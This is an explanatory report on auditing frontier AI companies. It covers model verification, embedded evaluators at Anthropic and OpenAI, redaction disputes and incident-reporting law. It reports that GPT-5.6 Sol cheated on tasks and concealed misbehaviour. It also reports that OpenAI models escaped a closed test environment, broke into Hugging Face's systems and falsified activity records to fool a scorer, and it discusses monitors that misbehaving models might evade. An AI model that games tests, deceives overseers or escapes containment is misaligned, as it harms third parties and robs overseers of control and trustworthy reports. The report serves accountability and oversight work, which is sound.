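An audit finding applies to the version the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change models, safeguards and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. But nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count. A company might also not tell its auditor about a change it considers minor.

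Auditing each model separately is expensive. At the group's estimated prices, a company that released ten models a year would pay $3 million to $6 million for limited audits of all of them. Giving auditors continuous access to the whole company might cost about the same.

Separate audits can also give the wrong impression of a company even when each one is correct. The flagship model may be safe while an internal one with broader permissions isn't. A model that behaves well in a chat may do harm as part of an agent that uses many tools. A company may protect its public interface well but store its weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

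An audit of the company can find these problems but miss a fault in a particular model, since a careful company can still release a bad one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the public interface continuously.

The yearly audit in Illinois mainly checks past compliance, which is the slowest of these jobs. In January 2029, an auditor could report whether a company had followed its framework in 2028, but could say little about a model due for release that June.

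A standing auditor would also save time at each release. It would already have a contract, secure equipment and people who know the company's systems, so it could use a short testing window for testing instead of setup. Since auditors are scarce, this seems better than hiring one under a new contract for every model, as long as important releases are still tested individually.

### Checking that customers get the audited model

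Even an audit finding that is still valid is little use to customers if they are using a different model from the one audited. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling anyone, such as sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, or letting the model reason for less time. If the provider did this only occasionally, customers couldn't tell from the replies. *IMMACULATE* (2026) mentions anecdotal complaints that models had become worse while their names stayed the same.

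Customers can statistically compare a provider's replies with replies from the original weights, using a test described in *From Models to Services* (2026). With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected the typical distortion about 77% of the time. But customers don't have the weights of a closed model, so they can only compare its replies with earlier ones. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the earlier model was the one the auditor tested.

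#### Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, wants each version of a model to carry a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes three steps:

1. The company publishes a hash for every version it deploys, as part of the model's name.
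2. It runs the tests for the system card inside a secure enclave, which makes a complete record that nobody can alter.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model in escrow, and the copy becomes public on a schedule set in advance, for example once public models are already more capable in every risky area.

After the model is released from escrow, anyone could compute its hash, rerun the tests and compare the results with the system card. The comparison works only if the model always gives the same reply to the same input, which requires special settings.

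Until then, a company could publish the hash of the audited model but run a cheaper one, and customers might have to wait years for proof. The prospect of later exposure would still discourage cheating. Publishing a hash costs very little, so companies could start now. The escrow is much harder to accept, because the company would eventually have to give away its model.

#### Proof from hardware

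A secure chip can provide evidence sooner. The chip measures the software that a machine has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that nobody can extract (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). A customer who checks the signature learns that the machine loaded the approved software.

Song objects that customers then have to trust the chip's maker and its defenses against attack. The method also works only on certain chips, not on the specialized ones Google and Amazon make for AI. A receipt signed by the provider would be worse, because it would come from the company the customer suspects.

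#### Proof from mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Song's method, the provider publishes a code that commits it to particular weights, hidden instructions and settings. After each reply, it produces a proof that it has a record of a computation matching all three. Customers can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

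Proving every step would take too long, so the method checks a random sample. If half of the computation is wrong, each check has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 1 in 2<sup>105</sup>. Even a provider that made 2<sup>64</sup> attempts would have less than about one chance in a trillion of avoiding detection.

But a limit of half lets a provider skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating are cruder, since switching to a cheaper model makes every part of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

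The method is also far from ready for frontier models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU. For the largest model tested, which has 30 billion parameters, Song proved only part of what a full proof would need and used public weights. Another system, *Sable* (2026), proves the exact computation but is suitable only for open-weight models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

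With these proofs, an auditor could eventually print the model's code in its report, and customers could check that their replies came from the same model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) address the other half of the problem, which is proving how well a committed model does on material chosen by an auditor, without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts they tested took 131 seconds.

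However, a product can be unsafe even if its model matches the audited one. Companies often use separate programs to block dangerous requests, which the current version of Song's method doesn't cover. A provider could turn off such a filter after the audit, and every proof would still pass.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI around the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would worsen the shortage.

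One reply is that no single organization needs all the experts. A lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or computer security, accounting firms could contribute auditing experience, and academics could work part-time after some training. Brundage and colleagues think this could provide broad coverage at the lower levels but not at the highest ones. Legal risk could also keep auditors away from the most dangerous models, because a small nonprofit can't afford a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

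### No agreed standard

Auditors also lack a standard for judging whether a company is safe. Companies mostly write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor may just be confirming that a company kept a very weak promise. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, has published a first standard, but it covers how evaluators work and what they disclose, such as their access and conflicts of interest.

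Auditors can still do useful work without a full standard. They need only a company's statement and the evidence to check whether it told the truth about its tests. Fixed standards can also do harm, because companies aim for the measurement instead of the goal. Brundage and colleagues prefer general goals with methods that change often. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the US.

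The industry may write its own rules first. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. These companies know the technology best, but they would also benefit from easy tests. Brundage and colleagues want many of the oversight body's board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

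### Paid by the company under audit

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their money from a few large clients.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract.

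Auditors could limit how much they earn from any one client. Other industries often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. Staying below that limit would be hard with so few frontier companies. An auditor that divided its work equally among the six companies in the White House Accord would get about 17% of its fees from each, so it would need other clients.

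Someone else could pay the auditors. Insurers are a natural choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but some are trying to exclude AI from their policies. A regulator could pay auditors from a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. There is little evidence on how well any of these options would work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. They ask for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for companies in the Accord to hire auditors of their own choosing.

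## Embedded evaluators and control over what they publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can see evidence that no system card contains. How much of that evidence reaches the public depends on their agreement with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such agreements in the fall of 2026, after promising them in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check the company's safety practices, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

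Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary access isn't enough. Tests of a model's final version come too late to catch problems that arise much earlier in development, like those behind the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. For example, an evaluator can't learn by sending prompts whether the company monitors every place where a model runs.

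METR (2026) ran into a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehavior, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. If a later model showed fewer faults, it might be better behaved or only better at evading the monitors. METR wrote that a normal pre-release test can't determine which is true, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

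### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and they have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information defined in advance. It also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, which gives it considerable control. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions computing and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. If Anthropic interprets these broadly, they could cover most of what a reader needs to judge how fast its research is moving.

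The same announcement says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said on the day of the announcement that access alone doesn't make an evaluation credible. Evaluators also need the right expertise, and their results are hard to compare if their methods are inconsistent.

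Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

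Staffing is a constraint. Six people would have been 12% to 29% of METR's staff at the end of 2025, and METR also has evaluations to do at OpenAI.

METR's record is better than Gyges's criticism suggests. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. So METR's social ties have not kept it from criticizing Anthropic in public, though they might still influence smaller judgments that nobody sees.

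Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic could end METR's access, unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners. By December 15, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, involving four organizations, on November 16. Each organization has a different job, and OpenAI adjusts its access to what the work requires.

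Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised the team access to selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant training data, and monitoring records, as well as conversations with researchers.

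Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect faults such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access includes a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

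METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for misbehavior that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organizations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors.

The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, which seems right because OpenAI could benefit a great deal from the help without outsiders receiving an assessment of its models.

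Three of the arrangements have fairly detailed terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A few models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
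| Company's control over the report | Can require redactions in set categories | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redaction of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | The conditions of the work and the effect of redactions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect of restrictions |

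The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in the table. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that severe risks can arise before release. If Transluce found a dangerous fault in a model that only OpenAI's staff used, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Transluce can still take such a finding to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee if that route isn't enough. In Bovens's terms, the committee is a forum that receives a fuller account than the public does.

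Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between a company and the organization that assesses it. These periods matter because AI companies and evaluators hire people with the same skills, and an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI might go easy on it.

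### What employees tell an evaluator

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer tells Apollo a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo's access covers the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Without that access, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, which OpenAI could refuse. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn that the monitor was off.

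The rule has some justification, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. It works badly when the employee is right and only the company has the records.

Apollo also can't talk freely to everyone. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk with Apollo. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is worried about a manager's decision may not want the company to know about the conversation.

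### Whether the pilots keep Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator who reads only finished documents may miss a concern that someone raised in chat and then dropped.

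Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the whole program, but is glad that OpenAI started it voluntarily and with credible partners. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Apollo has since become more critical. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, says OpenAI limited the work to "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo will struggle to judge whether models attempt subversion during internal use, which was one of the four subjects it announced.

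OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learns. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

A company can reasonably start with a small trial, especially when the evaluators will see some of its most valuable secrets, but this doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised more. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access. They haven't settled the details, so it is too early to tell whether the pilots will lead to what Altman promised or replace it.

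### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. On October 9, about five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

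The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

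Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it should know. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether the violation was serious.

Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful around evaluators. OpenAI's list of approved contacts might help some of them, because the company can't easily punish them for conversations it authorized. The list doesn't help employees who aren't on it. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 may not help them either, since they cover reports to officials and to responsible people inside the company, but not reports to METR.

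### METR's earlier agreements

METR worked under several agreements in 2026, and some gave companies much more control than Anthropic's October terms do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company in its first multi-company pilot, which took place that spring, could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. METR therefore had to keep every participant willing to stay, which weakened its position in any argument about a redaction.

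The companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments, but told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval.

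OpenAI had more power over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

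In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR was not paid and had API access for ten business days. It drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Readers of a jointly edited summary can't tell which sentences the company changed.

METR has sometimes reviewed the redactions too. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This is a useful safeguard because an outsider who has seen the missing passages can say whether the company had a good reason to hide them.

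### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They therefore started about two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team.

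METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with a clear goal about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the earlier rate was one unit of progress a month, then on the simplest reading AI added about 0.7 units a month and everything else added about 0.2.

METR also saw a substantial risk that the pace would increase by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, to between 2.5 and 5.7 times the earlier rate.

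METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

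Anthropic's rights were also broader than the October announcement suggests. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, not just information in set categories. METR may have been working under terms it agreed to before the embedded program began.

The missing evidence matters more than usual because it was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If the evidence had been clear, readers would lose little by trusting METR's summary, but as it is, they can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate was the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so even people who had seen the evidence may not all have agreed.

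The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

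The public statement was consistent with the estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In a separate review of that part of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not easily have challenged the company on this point, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators even when the company redacts most of the evidence.

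### The UK Parliament's request

Some members of the UK Parliament wanted to see the evidence themselves. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for the complete METR report by December 4, or an explanation of each redaction.

White (2026) refused in a letter on the day of the deadline. White writes that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and that the redacted information is commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The letter doesn't explain each redaction. White acknowledges that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

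Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepts there is a case for keeping commercial information out of the public version, but argues that this needn't stop a parliamentary committee from reading it in private. Byrne also says Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies are "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

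The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. Competitors can't learn from a report they never see, so the remaining danger is a leak. Anthropic could reduce that danger by letting a few committee members or technical advisers read the report in its London office without taking a copy. These readers might not interpret it much better than METR did, but they answer to voters and don't depend on Anthropic for access.

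### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside evaluators have too little to verify so far, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks discussions of outside evaluators have put "the cart before the horse". Amodei's pledge describes evaluators mainly as people who verify that a company keeps its commitments. Cotra works with METR on its investigations but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

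The argument begins with the lack of a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned during training to do well on tests. Companies will eventually need shared safety standards, but they can't write good ones without knowing the current risks, what other companies do about them and what works. Outsiders should therefore investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

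Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from going faster, could join the debate about standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows what published evidence adds to a verdict. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating:

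| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. The full report shows that METR didn't consider any of its time-horizon figures a robust measurement and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion might assume that the time-horizon test had supported it.

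#### Claims that evaluators can check now

Cotra may be too pessimistic about verification. Many of the claims that matter are ordinary factual ones, such as how many incidents happened during testing or whether a company really delayed a training run. An evaluator with the right records can check these without a mature science of alignment. For example, California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only a fraction of its testing incidents, and an embedded evaluator could have counted those incidents.

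The two jobs are also complementary. An evaluator already inside the company to check a training delay can notice things that deserve an investigation and follow them up if the agreement permits.

#### Trade secrets

Cotra's proposal suits evidence about safety methods well, because such evidence is often less valuable to a competitor than evidence about how to build a better model. If one company published exactly how its monitors work, rivals could copy them and everyone might be a little safer.

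It suits the November assessment much less well, because competitors may be able to use the best evidence that AI is speeding up research to speed up their own. Publishing that evidence could increase the risk METR was studying. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore serious, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff. Readers of the November report are in a much weaker position, because when a company removes most of the important evidence, they have to trust the evaluator's judgment, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

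An independent review of each redaction would help, like the one METR did for the Opus 4.6 report in March. Such a review would be more useful if the reviewer could overrule the company. Under the current terms, METR can tell readers that a redaction affected its conclusions, but it can't restore the passage.

#### Security

Some evidence, such as a report on the gaps in a company's monitoring, is dangerous to publish because it would help attackers. A common practice in computer security is responsible disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw gives the owner time to fix it before publishing. OpenAI's protocol for its pilots includes such a period.

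Confidential evidence can also leak from the evaluator. METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents. In one, in March, someone stole an access key for public models from a researcher's server, where a faulty app had silently disabled its own login check. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its normal work uses so much computing and partly because a developer had provided the credits for free.

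In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, it accidentally exposed a tool that could have revealed unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs. An outside researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the hackers took no non-public data in either incident, and it has since hired a security lead.

These near-misses support the companies' caution about letting secrets off their premises. They are a weaker reason to deny on-site access, where evaluators can work on the company's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic. They also don't justify keeping evidence from the public permanently. Thieves gain nothing by stealing what an evaluator has already published, and most trade secrets in AI lose their value quickly. Details of how Anthropic did research in August 2026 will probably be of little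 use to competitors two years later. Companies could set an expiry date for each redaction, but White's letter doesn't offer one.

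## Incident reports after something goes wrong

Incident reports can cover faults that a model's tests missed and accidents during training or testing. A system card describes the model on the day of its release, so it can't include the missed faults, and it usually comes too late to warn anyone about the accidents.

Someone has to notice an incident, decide whether it is serious enough to report, and notify the authorities and the victims. Investigators then work out what happened, and the company publishes the findings and corrects them when new facts emerge. In the best-known case so far, reporting went wrong at the first two steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

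### From the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| July 11 to 13 | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
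| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI acted quickly once its security staff understood the problem, disclosing it two days after the alert. But Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI told it whose models were responsible.

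The longer delay came earlier. The people who handled the July 5 incident didn't know what the other team had seen in May, so they treated a loss of control as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

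OpenAI has now written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### California's definition, clause by clause

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. An incident qualifies as critical if it meets any one of the four clauses in the definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

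| Clause | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, results in death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
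| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the fourth clause in detail. When they wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish their tasks. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was hardest to establish, because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

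By August 10, California had concluded that the breach fell short of the threshold. Sixteen days later, METR reported that some of the models had falsified parts of their activity records, which makes it much easier to argue that deception occurred. However, the falsification METR found was small in scale and mainly aimed at fooling the test's automated scorer.

The question of catastrophic risk also looks less clear than it did in July. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. That would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the breach revealed no additional risk. The state has nevertheless defended its narrow reading of the law. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

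Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report anything, although reports are meant to help establish such things. Their argument is strongest for the third clause. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report losing control of a model if nobody is hurt, even though the state could learn from the accident before a worse one happens.

### New York and the European Union

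New York copied California's four clauses, so its law probably wouldn't have covered the breach either. The main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will give a developer 72 hours after it determines that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which prevents a company from delaying the deadline by never formally reaching a conclusion.

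The EU's definition is wider. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the AI Act, which defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, and there is no billion-dollar minimum.

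Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health or property, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved, according to ALLAI (2025). The code itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Hugging Face's case fits that last category much better than anything in SB 53.

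If all these rules had applied and the deadlines had started on July 20, reports would have been due in New York by July 23, in the EU by July 25 and in California by August 4. OpenAI's public announcement came before all three dates. But if the law had covered any unauthorized internet access by a model under test, a 15-day deadline starting at the end of May would have required a report by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack.

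A report to a state doesn't need to contain much. New York will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The public won't see these reports, because California and New York both exempt them from records requests. California will start publishing a summary in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025), and New York will do so in 2028, with the incidents anonymized.

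### METR's six days at OpenAI

Because there was no legal duty to report, the public depended on OpenAI and on investigators OpenAI chose to admit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the models' behavior. Two of the three researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

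They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the models have?
3. What did the models do, and in what order?
4. How did the models reason about it?
5. Did the models hide their actions?
6. Did the models work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the last one. It was a fair request, because many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, which encouraged the models to look for ways to cheat.

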